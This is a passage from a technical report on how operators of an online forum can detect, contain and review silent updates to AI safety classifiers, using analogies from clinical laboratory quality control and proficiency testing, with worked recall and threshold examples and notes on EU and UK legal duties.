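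The University of Virginia's medical center had similar trouble with the same test. Westgard (2013), in *Could your laboratory catch this error?*, reports the Mayo Clinic's estimate that the error could cause about 50 false positives for every 1,000 patients tested. Each new lot had passed a comparison with the previous lot on a few patient samples, but detecting the growing error that way would have taken hundreds.

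Larger test sets do not remove this danger for a deployer. Suppose each of four updates newly misses 18 of 1,000 harmful items and newly catches 8. Each time, recall falls by one point, with an interval from −1.8 to −0.2, so every update passes a two-point limit. After the fourth update, recall has fallen from 95 to 91 percent. If the latest version misses 60 items that the original caught and catches 20 that the original missed, the interval for the total change is −5.5 to −2.5 points, which clearly fails the two-point limit.

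The deployer should therefore compare every new version with the original baseline and apply its acceptance limit to the difference. This comparison works only for items that have been in the set from the start, which is the main reason to keep a locked core.

The deployer should compare the updated classifier with the previous version as well as the original. Suppose earlier updates raised recall from 95 to 98 percent, and the newest one lowers it to 95 again. The new version matches the original, but it misses 50 of every 1,000 harmful messages, up from 20 in the previous version. If the deployer cut its review team while recall was at 98 percent, the product is now less safe than it was at the start.

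The original version may not be a good standard either. A laboratory's first lot may have been unusual, and comparing later lots with it would then preserve the error. A deployer can partly avoid this problem because it compares both versions with human labels. If the original caught only 80 percent of self-harm messages, the forum shouldn't accept an update that catches 79 percent just because the difference is small.

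### Small changes near the threshold

The faulty prostate-specific antigen (PSA) results at SA Pathology came from a small upward shift that mattered only at very low levels. If a test lot adds 0.05 nanograms per millilitre, for example, a level of 5 becomes 5.05 and nobody's treatment changes, but a level of 0.01 after prostate surgery becomes 0.06, which could look like returning cancer.

According to SBS's *SA prostate kits 'not faulty'*, about 100 men received false positive results. The errors were discovered after a urologist ordered new tests for about 30 patients and the results were negative. Siemens, which supplied the kits, said its own investigation had found no fault in them. Part of the difficulty was that doctors relied on very low readings. The TGA, Australia's regulator of medical products, said in a separate notice that doctors were using values below 0.2 to watch for returning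 cancer, and that Siemens was revising its instructions to clarify what the test was for.

For a classifier, the corresponding mistake is to test mostly clear cases. If an update lowers every score by 0.03, a message that used to score 0.95 is still blocked, but one that used to score 0.42 now scores 0.39 and no longer reaches a reviewer. A test set with few items between 0.40 and 0.43 could miss the problem.

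The deployer should count how many items it has near each threshold it uses. The forum has three: 0.20 for the email digest, 0.40 for review and 0.80 for blocking. Items near 0.40 can't be used to tell whether the digest has begun to include worrying posts. The deployer should repeat the count whenever someone adds a use, because a new feature can make a previously unimportant range of scores important, as happened with very low PSA readings.

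The forum should choose harmful messages from both sides of each threshold. A set containing only messages that scored just above 0.40 would favour the old version, which caught all of them.

### Can a deployer predict which items will get worse?

If deployers could predict negative flips, they could label fewer items and send risky messages straight to a reviewer. Sheng and Lu studied five updates of open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks. They tested whether any measurable signal could predict which of the items the old model had answered correctly the new model would get wrong.

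One candidate signal was the new model's confidence in its answer. Others measured how much the two models differed on the same item, for example how much less probability the new model assigned to the old model's answer. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while the comparisons between models helped more often with harder mathematics and programming. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely improved on the best one. The negative flips were not simply the questions on which the old model had been least confident.

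Multiple-choice questions are the closest of these tasks to moderation, since the model picks from a fixed list. A score near the threshold on the new version is therefore a reasonable, though untested, warning sign of a flip in a safety classifier. Such scores are a good way to choose which messages people read first, but they can't replace the validation set because some flips will have scores far from the threshold. Most of the other signals require access to a model's internal calculations, which a moderation endpoint doesn't provide. Some of the evidence is also limited, as one programming benchmark had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update.

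### Rerun the whole product

A new version can pass every test on the validation set and still make the product less safe. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose evaluating the whole deployed system, including its other models, its checks and its human reviewers. Their score starts with the value the system delivers and subtracts the costs of computing, retries, human review and ordinary failures. Instead of subtracting severe harms, they require the system to keep the probability of each one below a fixed limit, however well it does otherwise. Under such a rule, 48 new catches in other categories could not make up for 36 new misses of self-harm.

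Other filters may catch some of the items a classifier misses, so the product's misses can grow by more or less than the classifier's. Suppose the forum also runs a word filter, which catches 5 of the 8 self-harm items that the old version missed, so 3 get through. The new version misses 42. If its new misses are mostly hints without obvious keywords, the filter might catch only 8 of the 42, and 34 would get through. The classifier's misses would have grown about fivefold, but the product's would have grown about elevenfold. If the new misses were full of keywords, the filter might catch nearly all of them, and the number getting through might hardly change.

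A new version with better recall may hold more messages than human reviewers have time to read. The forum normally holds 100 of its 5,000 daily messages. Suppose its reviewers can read 120 a day. If the new version holds 3 percent, or 150 messages, the backlog grows by 30 a day. After ten days, 300 are waiting, and a newly held message about self-harm waits two and a half days for a reviewer. Abbas and colleagues warn of a similar effect in computing, where a system close to its capacity may shorten its inputs or switch off a check to keep up.

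Speed can matter as much as accuracy. If the forum waits two seconds for a score and a slower new version takes longer than that on 1 percent of posts, the forum publishes 50 posts a day unchecked. A validation run without that time limit would not reveal the problem, because every post would get a score.

The model that writes the forum chatbot's replies may have changed too. Suppose 10,000 risky questions used to produce 50 harmful replies, and the classifier caught 95 percent of them, so two or three reached users. If the same questions now produce 100 harmful replies and the classifier catches 90 percent, ten reach users. To separate the two causes, the forum can first run stored replies through the new classifier. Any difference from the old classifier's results must then come from the classifier. The forum can then ask the chatbot the same questions again and test the new replies.

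Format changes are a particular risk when a language model acts as the classifier. Chishti and colleagues tested Claude models and found that tasks with SQL and authentication code were fairly stable from one model to the next, while tasks that required structured output often broke. Some models added explanations when told to return only code, and one wrapped its answer in extra data. If a moderation model adds a sentence of explanation to a verdict that used to be one word, the forum's software may not recognize the verdict and may publish the post.

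Chishti and colleagues also saw a database function from Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one test the next, which they took as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and some prompts passed in one run and failed in another without any update, so the failure may have been ordinary variation. A deployer whose classifier varies like this should run each item several times on both versions and compare the pass rates.

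The forum can test its remaining rules by replaying last month's messages, with the new scores, through a copy of its software. The replay shows how many posts the forum would have held, how many accounts it would have suspended and how many posts it would have left out of the digest. The suspension rule needs this test most because it multiplies small errors. The copy must not send real warnings or suspend anyone.

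### If nobody stored the old scores

A deployer without stored scores can still generate them if a pinned version or an older alias works. It should first resend some messages whose earlier outcomes appear in its logs, to check that this is the version it used before. It should then score the validation set immediately, before the provider retires that version.

If the old version is gone, the logs may still show what the product did. A message that the forum held must have scored above 0.40, even if nobody recorded the score. Suppose reviewers had confirmed 500 held messages as harmful, and the new version catches only 430 of them, a loss of 14 percent. These messages can't be used to measure new catches, because the old version caught all of them. But if the old recall was about 95 percent, the new recall must be between about 82 and 87 percent. The low end assumes the new version catches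 nothing the old one missed, and the high end assumes it catches everything the old one missed. Both are too low for a product that requires 93 percent.

If the deployer kept old messages, it can also run a frozen reference classifier on them and compare flag rates. The comparison can suggest when the change happened and roughly how large it was, but not whether the new decisions are right.

The most important question is whether the new version meets the deployer's fixed recall floor, which the deployer can test without old scores by labeling a fresh set of messages. In the example with 1,000 items, the new version's overall recall is 95 percent, with a 90 percent interval of about 93.9 to 96.1, which is entirely above a floor of 93. Its recall on self-harm is 79 percent, with an interval of about 74 to 84, which is entirely below the floor. The forum would know that the classifier is not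 good enough for self-harm messages, but not whether the update caused the problem.

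## Respond when the classifier fails or the result is unclear

A full comparison of two versions can take days, and a failing classifier lets harmful messages through in the meantime. The forum should therefore act in this order:

1. Rerun the control set and check its own recent changes.
2. Contain the risk with a temporary measure.
3. Run the full comparison on the validation set.
4. Decide whether to keep the new version, change the threshold or replace the classifier.
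5. Review the decisions made since the last good check.
6. Inform the people affected and the provider.

US rules in the eCFR require a laboratory's procedure manual to describe what staff should do if a test system stops working. The forum needs a similar page that names who may order each measure, because the alarm may go off at night.

### Confirm the alarm

*Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*, a 2024 review, recommends opening a fresh vial after a bad control result. It warns against rerunning the same vial, which laboratory staff are often tempted to do, because the second result will probably be within limits anyway. If the fresh vial fails too, the laboratory stops reporting results until it has found and corrected the fault.

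During a gradual rollout, a normal result on a second run can be misleading. If 10 percent of requests go to the new model, an item that reached it on the first run has a 90 percent chance of reaching the old one on the second. For each item whose result changed, the forum should resend the message about 20 times, which gives it an 88 percent chance of reaching the new model at least once.

The forum also has to rule out other causes that coincide with an update. MLO's *QC practices that prevent inaccurate results from reagent lot variances* advises laboratories to retest control material just before changing lots, so that they don't blame the new lot for an earlier shift. The forum can do the same before any planned switch. After a silent update, it can only compare the time of the shift with its own release history.

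If the scores of plainly harmful items have collapsed, the forum should contain the risk first and look for the cause afterwards.

### Contain the risk

| Measure | Cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a pinned version | Little, if one still works | Loses any improvements, and the version will eventually retire |
| Add a second filter | Fees and slower responses | More wrongful blocks, and another company receives users' messages |
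| Lower the threshold | Nothing to set up | More harmless messages held or blocked |
| Send more messages to human review | Staff time | A backlog that delays urgent cases |
| Suspend a feature | Lost use of the product | Users may lose help they need |

Returning to a pinned version is usually best. OpenAI ended its 2023 fault by going back to an earlier version. Before switching, the forum should run the control set on the pinned version, because a fault in shared preprocessing or serving could affect both versions.

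A second filter helps less if it misses the same messages as the first. Suppose recall on the large product has fallen to 90 percent, so the classifier misses 100 of 1,000 harmful messages a day. A second filter that catches 60 of those 100 raises recall to 96 percent, but one that catches only 20 raises it to 92 percent, below the product's 93 percent floor. The five services that Hartmann and colleagues audited all missed coded hate speech, so combining two of them may do little to catch it.

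At list prices, screening a million 200-character messages a day would cost about $200 with Amazon's service and $1,000 with Google's. Microsoft's older moderation service would cost $400, but its limit of 10 requests a second allows only 864,000 messages a day. Reviewing may cost more than screening. If the second filter wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless messages that the first one passes, reviewers get about 9,900 more messages a day, which take 83 hours to review at 30 seconds each. The deployer also needs a data-processing contract with the second company before sending it any messages, so it should arrange one before an emergency.

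Lowering the threshold is the fastest response, but nobody has tested the lower value, so the forum should send the additional messages it flags to reviewers instead of blocking them. OpenAI likewise advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. Since the forum's reviewers can read only 120 messages a day, they should read the likely self-harm messages first.

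The forum can stay open while a feature is suspended. Closing it could cut people off from support at a bad moment. Its operators can pause automatic account suspensions and the weekly digest with almost no disruption. They could also hold images, or posts from accounts less than a week old. Each temporary measure needs an owner and an end date, or it may become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

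### Decide what to do with the new version

If the comparison shows the update is an improvement, the forum should keep it. Suppose recall rises from 95 to 97 percent and the false-positive rate stays at 1 percent. The forum checks that its reviewers can handle the new workload, lifts the temporary measures, records a new baseline and keeps the old one on file. It can also run the new version on old posts. On the large product, the old version missed 20 messages a day that the new one would have caught, so about 600 from the past month may still be online.

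A mixed result may justify using both versions. If the update improves every category except self-harm, the deployer can use the new version for the other categories and pin the old version for self-harm. This doubles the number of requests and works only until the provider retires the old version.

The deployer should decide before the test what to do if the result is unclear. Suppose the new version catches 285 of 300 harmful items. Its measured recall is 95 percent, but the 90 percent interval runs from 92.9 to 97.1, so its true recall might be below the 93 percent floor. If the deployer labels 600 more harmful items and recall stays at 95 percent, the interval narrows to 93.8 to 96.2, and the version passes. A recheck gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck, so the deployer should allow only one and set a stricter pass mark for both checks. While the result is unclear, the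 deployer should keep temporary measures in place for any category in which a miss could lead to a death.

The forum shouldn't reset its control baseline until it knows the cause of the alarm. If the cause is a bug in its own text preparation, a new baseline would hide the bug. If it is a temporary fault at the provider, a new baseline would make the classifier look abnormal once the provider repaired it. The gentamicin laboratory had reset its control targets when it changed methods, and staff then let several low control results pass.

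### Reset the threshold

If the new version still separates harmful from harmless messages but scores both lower, a new threshold may be enough. The deployer should wait until the control scores have settled before setting it. MLO warns that calibrating a laboratory instrument during a period of unusual scatter can turn a temporary fault into a lasting one.

The deployer then splits its labelled items in half at random within each category, keeping messages from the same user or incident together. It chooses the threshold using one half and checks it on the other. The table gives invented results for the first half, which contains 1,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless items. The large product's limits apply, so recall must be at least 93 percent and the false-positive rate at most 1.25 percent.

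| Threshold | Harmful items caught | Recall | Harmless items flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (current) | 900 | 90.0% | 48 | 0.60% |
| 0.35 | 931 | 93.1% | 60 | 0.75% |
| 0.30 | 956 | 95.6% | 76 | 0.95% |
| 0.25 | 968 | 96.8% | 112 | 1.40% |

A threshold of 0.35 only just meets the recall floor, and 0.25 flags too many harmless items, so the deployer chooses 0.30. That threshold catches 950 harmful items in the second half and flags 80 harmless ones. Recall is 95.0 percent (90 percent interval 93.9 to 96.1), and the false-positive rate is 1.0 percent (0.8 to 1.2). Both intervals are within the limits, so the threshold passes.

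The results are slightly worse on the second half, which is common because the deployer picked the threshold that suited the first. If 0.30 had failed, the deployer would have needed new items to test another threshold, because trying values on the second half until one passed would have made that half useless as a check.

Lowering the threshold until the flag rate returns to its usual 2 percent is quicker, but it restores only the number of flagged messages. The classifier could still flag 20,000 messages a day while missing twice as much harm as before. The forum also has to repeat the exercise for the digest at 0.20 and for blocking at 0.80, because the scores may have moved by different amounts near those thresholds.

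### When no threshold works

Moving the threshold changes which messages are flagged but not how the classifier ranks them, so it can't separate harmful and harmless messages that now get the same scores.

Suppose the 100 harmful messages that the large product misses each day all score 0.05 or lower. Seventy of them score between 0.02 and 0.05, along with 150,000 harmless messages. To reach 93 percent recall, the product must catch 30 of those 70. If the harmful and harmless messages are both spread evenly over that range, the product would also flag at least 64,000 more harmless messages, which would take reviewers more than 500 hours a day. The false-positive rate would rise to about 7 percent, far above the 1.25 percent limit.

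The deployer has this problem if, in a table like the one above, every threshold with enough recall produces too many false positives. It then needs information that the failing score doesn't contain. Another category's score may help, since a message that no longer scores high for self-harm in general might still score high for self-harm intent. Otherwise the deployer needs a pinned version, a second filter or a different classifier. A deployer that receives only flags has no threshold to adjust, so it has to start with one of these three options.

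### Review past decisions

Repairing the classifier doesn't correct the messages it has already misjudged. US medical laboratories must evaluate all patient results from a failed run and from the time since the last acceptable one. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* describes a common method, in which staff retest patient samples in batches of ten, working backwards from the failure until a batch needs no corrections. That batch roughly marks when the fault began.

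This method suits a fault that affects most samples. If only one result in ten needs correction, a batch of ten has a 35 percent chance of containing none, and staff could stop too early. On the large product, an update that adds 50 misses among a million messages affects one message in 20,000. A deployer that copied the laboratory rule would almost certainly find none of these misses in the first batch of ten and stop there.

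The deployer should instead review the whole period from the last good control run until containment. Its logs may help narrow that period. Users often post identical short messages, and the stored fingerprints make these easy to find. If one common phrase scored 0.46 until Tuesday afternoon and 0.34 afterwards, the change probably happened on Tuesday.

After a week, the large product has seven million messages to check. Rescoring them all with a pinned version would take more than three days at 25 requests a second, the limit Hartmann and colleagues list for OpenAI's endpoint. The deployer could start with messages that the new version scored just below the threshold. If those are 3 percent of the total, rescoring them takes a little over two hours. If the pinned version would have held 2,800 of them, reviewers can read those in about 23 hours. The deployer should also rescore a random sample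 of the lowest-scoring messages, since an update can lower the scores of some harmful messages to far below the threshold.

The forum should also restore wrongly blocked posts, lift any suspensions that depended on the blocks and remove the false flags from users' records. If a week-old post suggests that its author was in danger, a moderator should contact the author as well as removing the post.

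The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a laboratory that finds an error to promptly notify the person who ordered the test, issue a corrected report and keep the original alongside it. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics*, from Croatia, adds that staff should clearly label both versions. The forum should likewise log the corrected decision without overwriting the original, which it may need if a user appeals.

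### How often to check

The size of the review depends on how long the fault went unnoticed. If the classifier's recall on the large product falls from 95 to 90 percent, it misses 50 more of the product's 1,000 harmful messages each day. With weekly checks, up to 7 × 50 = 350 extra misses accumulate before the next check. The average is 175 if the update is equally likely to come at any time in the week.

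The table compares four schedules, assuming that the first check after an update always detects it, 1 percent of checks cause a false alarm, the control set has 200 items, and the provider charges $0.40 per 1,000 requests.

| Schedule | Most extra misses before the next check | Average | Requests, cost a year | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 350 | 175 | $4 | 0.5 |
| Daily | 50 | 25 | $29 | 4 |
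| Every six hours | About 13 | 6 | $117 | 15 |
| Hourly | 2 | 1 | $701 | 88 |

Moving from weekly to daily checks is clearly worthwhile, because it avoids up to 300 misses for $25 a year. Going from six-hourly to hourly checks avoids at most ten or so more and causes 73 more false alarms a year. If no one is awake to respond to an alarm for eight hours, the product misses about 17 more harmful messages, whichever schedule it uses.

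Laboratories face the same choice. In a survey cited in *Internal quality control*, 54 percent of laboratories reported running controls once a day in 2021. *Analytical Sigma metrics* calls such schedules rules of thumb and explains that a model Curt Parvin published in 2008 made it possible to base them on patients' risk. *Risk-based redesign of internal quality control procedures for emergency immunoassays* applies this idea in China, allowing 1,000 patient samples between control runs for tests with a wide margin of accuracy but only 45 for those with the narrowest. A classifier just above its recall floor similarly needs more frequent checks than one well above it, because a smaller change can make it fail.

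The deployer can calculate an interval from the harm it will tolerate:

longest interval in days = tolerable extra misses ÷ extra misses per day

If the large product's team can tolerate 20 extra misses and wants to catch a five-point drop, it should check every 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4 days, or about every ten hours. It must subtract any expected response delay from that interval.

Some laboratories avoid much of the review by holding results until the next control run passes, a practice that *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* calls bracketed control. The forum can't hold every post for hours, but it can run the control set just before sending the weekly digest and suspend accounts only after the nightly check passes.

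### When the messages are gone

If the large product's operator deletes message text after three days and discovers the fault after seven, it can recheck only about 150 of the 350 extra misses. The operator should therefore keep text long enough to cover the time between checks, plus the time needed to confirm a problem and complete the review. With daily checks, two weeks would usually be enough. If a small change takes two months to notice, though, most of the messages it affected would already have been deleted.

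Public posts are easier to check because harmful messages that got through are still on the site unless someone has removed them. Blocked posts, private chats and chatbot replies may exist only in the logs. EU and UK data protection law sets no general time limit for keeping these logs, but companies may not keep personal data longer than their purpose requires. The forum can justify keeping the text for a short time, with restricted access, by documenting that it needs the text for these reviews. After an alarm, it should pause routine deletion of logs from the affected period, as far as the law allows.

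When a laboratory can no longer retest a sample, it issues a corrected report listing the result as invalid. The forum can similarly mark the affected decisions as unverified and stop counting those flags towards suspensions.

### Record the incident and tell the provider

Several dates are easy to confuse later. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft template, has separate fields for when an incident happened, when the company detected it and when the company realised it had to report it. The forum's record should also include:

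- the last good control run and the estimated start of the change
- each temporary measure, with its start, its end and who approved it
- the results of the full comparison and the limits in force
- the number of decisions reviewed, corrected and beyond recovery
- the cause, or a statement that nobody has found it
- a later check that the repair worked.

People responsible for the product should hear about a serious failure from their own staff. SBS's *More problems with prostate tests in SA* reported that South Australia's health minister was angry to learn of the testing errors from journalists.

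The report to the provider should give the time range, region, requested and returned model names, and a few request identifiers. A few examples with their old and new scores will help the provider reproduce the problem. The forum should write new examples instead of sharing users' messages or its test items. The forum should also ask whether anything changed during that period, whether other customers reported the same problem, and whether the old version is still available. If its contract includes a notice clause, it should ask for the notice it didn't receive.

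### Legal duties in the EU and UK

Neither the EU nor the UK has a general rule that a company must tell users or a regulator whenever a safety classifier gets worse. The duties that could apply depend on the product.

| Law | Products covered | What it may require after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Services that host users' content for people in the EU | Reasons for each restriction, and a report to the police of suspected crimes that threaten life |
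| UK Online Safety Act | Forums and similar services with links to the UK | A written risk assessment, and a new one before a significant change |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | A report of serious incidents to a national authority |
| EU and UK data protection law | Companies that handle personal data | Notice of certain security breaches |

The forum falls under the Digital Services Act if it serves people in the EU. When it blocks a post, it must usually tell the author why and whether it used automated means. Platforms above the small-company threshold must also offer a complaints process that doesn't leave decisions to software alone. They must publish error rates for their automated moderation, and a silent mid-year update could make a single annual figure misleading.

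The UK's Online Safety Act requires services that children are likely to use to protect children from content that encourages suicide or self-harm. A forum can't assess a silent update before it happens, but it should revisit its risk assessment once it learns of one. Its response, such as permanently replacing the classifier, may also count as a significant change that needs an assessment before the forum makes it. Ofcom, the regulator, can demand information about what happened.

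The AI Act's incident-reporting rule doesn't cover the forum's moderation, which is not a high-risk use. Article 73, described in the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) notice, requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists death, serious damage to health and violations of fundamental rights among the qualifying harms. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a change to the law postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Commission had expected incident reporting to begin in August 2026, so a company with a high-risk system should take legal advice on whether that duty already applies.

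A missed harmful post is not normally a data breach, because breach rules concern security failures that expose, alter or destroy personal data. But the forum could cause a breach if it sent users' messages to the wrong company while rushing to set up a second filter.

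## Compare results across deployers through proficiency testing

A deployer that asks its provider whether other customers have seen the same change has to rely on the provider's answer. Clinical laboratories can find out whether others see the same change in a test's results without the manufacturer's help. They use proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their results. US law requires this of laboratories that run anything beyond the simplest tests. About 35,967 laboratories fell into this group in January 2020, according to the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022).

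### How a laboratory scheme runs

The organiser prepares a set of samples and establishes the right answer for each, called the assigned value. Each laboratory tests the samples as if they came from patients and submits its results. The organiser reveals the assigned values and sends out scores only after the deadline. Thompson (2006), in an international protocol for chemical laboratories, suggests two to ten rounds a year. Under the protocol, organisers reject late results and nobody may correct a result after submitting it, because the test covers calculating, checking and reporting as well as measurement.

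The US rules, in eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements*, are more specific.

| Matter | US rule |
|---|---|
| Organiser | A private nonprofit, a government agency or a state's agent |
| Samples | At least five per event for most tests |
| Events | At least three a year for most tests, two for tuberculosis and related bacteria |
| Pass mark | 80 percent for most tests, 100 percent for blood typing and compatibility |
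| No results by the deadline | A score of zero |
| Repeated failure | Sanctions are possible after failing two events in a row, or two out of three |
| Scores | The organiser reports them within 60 days of the deadline |

Other rules forbid laboratories to give the samples special treatment. The usual staff must test them alongside patients' samples, by the usual method and the usual number of times. The person who ran the test and the laboratory's director must sign a statement that the samples were tested this way. Laboratories may not discuss their results with one another before the deadline, even if they belong to the same company. They also may not send a sample to another laboratory for a test they are certified to run. A laboratory that does so intentionally can lose its certificate for at least a year.

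An event with only five samples mainly catches gross errors. A laboratory that gets 30 percent of samples wrong still has a 53 percent chance of getting at least four out of five right. Over three events, it has about a 46 percent chance of failing at least two. A fall in a classifier's recall from 95 to 90 percent would be almost impossible to detect in a test of this size, so a scheme for classifiers needs far more items.

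### How organisers score a result

For results that are numbers, the usual score is

z = (result − assigned value) ÷ allowed standard deviation

Thompson insists that the allowed standard deviation should depend on what people use the results for. An uncertainty of 10 percent is probably adequate for many environmental measurements, but a buyer of scrap containing gold needs a much smaller one. If the organiser instead set the allowed deviation from the spread of the participants' results, a round in which everyone did badly would loosen the limit.

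*Organisation of Multi-Mycotoxin Proficiency Tests*, an evaluation of laboratories that measure fungal toxins, follows ISO 13528, the statistical standard for such schemes (current edition ISO, 2022), in interpreting z-scores. Scores up to 2 in absolute value are acceptable, those between 2 and 3 are questionable, and those of 3 or more are unacceptable. Eurachem also calls a questionable score a warning signal and an unacceptable score an action signal. As on a control chart, a single warning signal means little, but an action signal calls for an investigation.

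Many US limits are fixed percentages instead, and some are too loose for particular patients. For prostate-specific antigen, the limit is 20 percent or 0.2 nanograms per millilitre, whichever is greater. A laboratory that reported 0.06 for a sample with a true level of 0.01 would pass, even though small errors at such low levels caused the false positives at SA Pathology. A scheme for classifiers would similarly need a tighter limit for self-harm than for insults, and a separate score for false positives.

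### When everyone in the comparison has the same fault

A laboratory's score depends on where the assigned value comes from. When no reference method exists, the US rules let the organiser use the average of a peer group, meaning laboratories with similar instruments, methods or reagents. Using the peer average is fair to a laboratory whose method gives high results on the scheme's artificial samples but not on patients' blood. However, it also hides any fault shared by the whole group, as happened with Roche's gentamicin test in Australia.

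Suppose every deployer that uses one classifier has a recall of 0.78, users of other classifiers average 0.92, and the allowed standard deviation is 0.04. Compared with others using the same classifier, each of these deployers scores (0.78 − 0.78) ÷ 0.04 = 0, a perfect result. Compared with users of the other classifiers, each scores (0.78 − 0.92) ÷ 0.04 = −3.5, which calls for action.

Averaging all participants together doesn't solve the problem, because the faulty results pull the average down.

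| Share of participants with the faulty classifier | Average of all participants | Score of those with the faulty classifier | Score of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.906 | −3.15 | +0.35 |
| 20% | 0.892 | −2.8 | +0.7 |
| 50% | 0.850 | −1.75 | +1.75 |
| 80% | 0.808 | −0.7 | +2.8 |

If 50 percent of deployers have the faulty classifier, every deployer's score is acceptable, and if 80 percent have it, only the deployers with the better classifier get a warning. The US rules remove results more than three standard deviations from the average and then recalculate it, but at most a tenth of results can be that far below an average, so this step cannot remove a large faulty group.

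Yes/no tests have the same weakness. Under the US rules, an answer counts as correct if at least 80 percent of ten or more expert laboratories, or of all participants, agree on it. If 80 percent of participating forums used a classifier that missed a hint of self-harm, "harmless" could become the correct answer. A scheme for classifiers should therefore take its correct answers from human labelers, not from participants' results.

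The US rules also forbid organisers from defining a peer group by reagent lot, which would compare laboratories that had a bad lot only with one another. This safeguard would be weaker for classifiers. Laboratories with the same kit often use different lots at the same time, so a bad lot can stand out within the group. But deployers that use the same alias may all move to a new version on the same day, leaving nobody in the group with the old one.

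### A proposed scheme for safety filters

The following design is a proposal that adapts the laboratory rules, and its numbers are illustrations.

1. An independent nonprofit runs the scheme. Deployers join and state which classifier, model name and thresholds they use.
2. For each round, the organiser collects or writes new harmful and harmless items, and a panel labels them using a published definition.
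3. Each deployer sends its items through the same account, region and software as its users' messages, spread over several days. Its software blocks publication of the items and any action against a user.
4. For every item, the deployer reports the scores, the flag, the action its product would have taken, the time, and the model names it requested and received.
5. After the deadline, the organiser scores each deployer against the panel's labels and groups the results by provider, model name, region and language.
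6. Between rounds, the deployers report alarms from their own control sets, and the organiser warns everyone when several users of one classifier report a change together.

New items are necessary because models become overfitted even to hidden test sets if the sets never change, as *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) points out. The items also have to behave like real messages when a classifier changes. *Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing* (Wang, Plebani and colleagues, 2020) describes a lack of materials that behave like real patient samples as a major hurdle for schemes that test glucose meters.

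Participants shouldn't all get exactly the same items. If 40 forums send the same 25 harmful messages to one classifier, 39 of the 40 sets of results add little, and a recall estimate of 0.92 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If each forum gets a different 25, the combined estimate is based on 1,000 messages and its standard error falls below 1 point.

But 25 items are too few to judge an individual forum, so every forum could also receive the same 100 harmful items. If two forums using the same classifier get different scores on these shared items, the provider may be introducing a new version gradually, or one of the forums may be preparing its text differently.

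The alarms in step 6 matter because scores from a full round arrive too late. If an update caused the large product to miss 50 more harmful messages a day, it would miss 3,000 more in the 60 days US organisers are allowed for reporting scores. Pooled alarms can be much faster. Suppose 40 forums use the same classifier, and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on any day. If those false alarms are independent, four or more will occur on the same day only about once in four years. If each forum's control set has just a 25 percent chance of detecting an update, the update would still cause four or more alarms 99.5 percent of the time.

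A forum might reasonably ignore one weak alarm, but it should take seriously simultaneous alarms at ten forums. The forums would have to share only when each alarm occurred, not their test items. This reasoning fails if they all use the same monitoring software, since one bug could then set off every alarm.

### The requirements of Hartmann and colleagues

Hartmann and colleagues derive ten requirements from the failures they found in Perspective. They wrote these requirements for a research tool that measures toxicity and have not tested them on a working system. Most also apply to a shared testing scheme, and the last column of the table lists possible ways to apply them.

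| Requirement | What it asks for | What it would mean for a shared scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A record of the model, data and metric, with a fixed version | Store the model names, time and region with every result |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying | Publish the definition of harm behind the labels |
| Contextuality | Scores that consider the speaker, the target and earlier messages | Include conversations as well as single posts |
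| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree | Report the panel's votes, not only the majority |
| Multilinguality | Separate validation for every language | Publish separate results for each language |
| Independence | An open-source tool, separate from vendors and from what it evaluates | Let no provider run the scheme or supply the labels |
| Transparency | Model weights, training data and labelling rules open to audit | Publish the methods, and the items once they are retired |
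| Legitimacy | A definition agreed with affected communities, with disagreements preserved | Include people who have experienced self-harm on the panel |
| Accountability | Continuous independent audits, with published findings and repairs | Have outsiders audit the organiser, and publish providers' replies |
| Sustainability | Funding that survives the loss of any one funder | Limit each funder's share of the budget |

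Hartmann and colleagues consider seven of the ten relevant to any measurement tool. Of the other three, uncertainty and legitimacy matter when people disagree about what they are measuring, and contextuality is specific to abusive language. All ten therefore apply to a scheme for text filters, but transparency conflicts with keeping test items hidden. Publishing each round's items after the round ends would resolve most of that conflict, although private or dangerous items would have to stay hidden.

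Independence also rules out labeling the items with a large provider's classifier. Researchers used Perspective both to label training data and to evaluate the resulting models, so a model that had learned Perspective's mistakes could score well by repeating them.

Parts of a proficiency-testing scheme already exist. MLCommons, a nonprofit whose AI risk working group includes companies, academics and civil society groups, maintains a versioned public benchmark called AILuminate. In 2022 it also took over Dynabench, a testing platform that began inside Meta. AI Watchman publicly monitors OpenAI's endpoint, but it sends its own collection of Wikipedia pages, so it can't show whether results differ between deployers. Hartmann and colleagues want three scholarly associations in computing, language technology and communication research to set up a permanent group to oversee model versions, labelling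 rules and archives. That group could be a suitable host for a proficiency-testing scheme, though Hartmann and colleagues don't propose one.

### Objections to a shared scheme

Deployers have different policies and thresholds, so a poor result may reflect a deployer's choice of settings rather than a fault. Suppose two forums use the same classifier, and one holds messages that score above 0.40 while the other holds those above 0.60. The first catches 92 of 100 harmful items and the second catches 80. If both report the classifier's score for each item, the organiser can recalculate the results at 0.40 and find that both would have caught the same 92. The organiser can't do this for deployers that receive only flags from the classifier.

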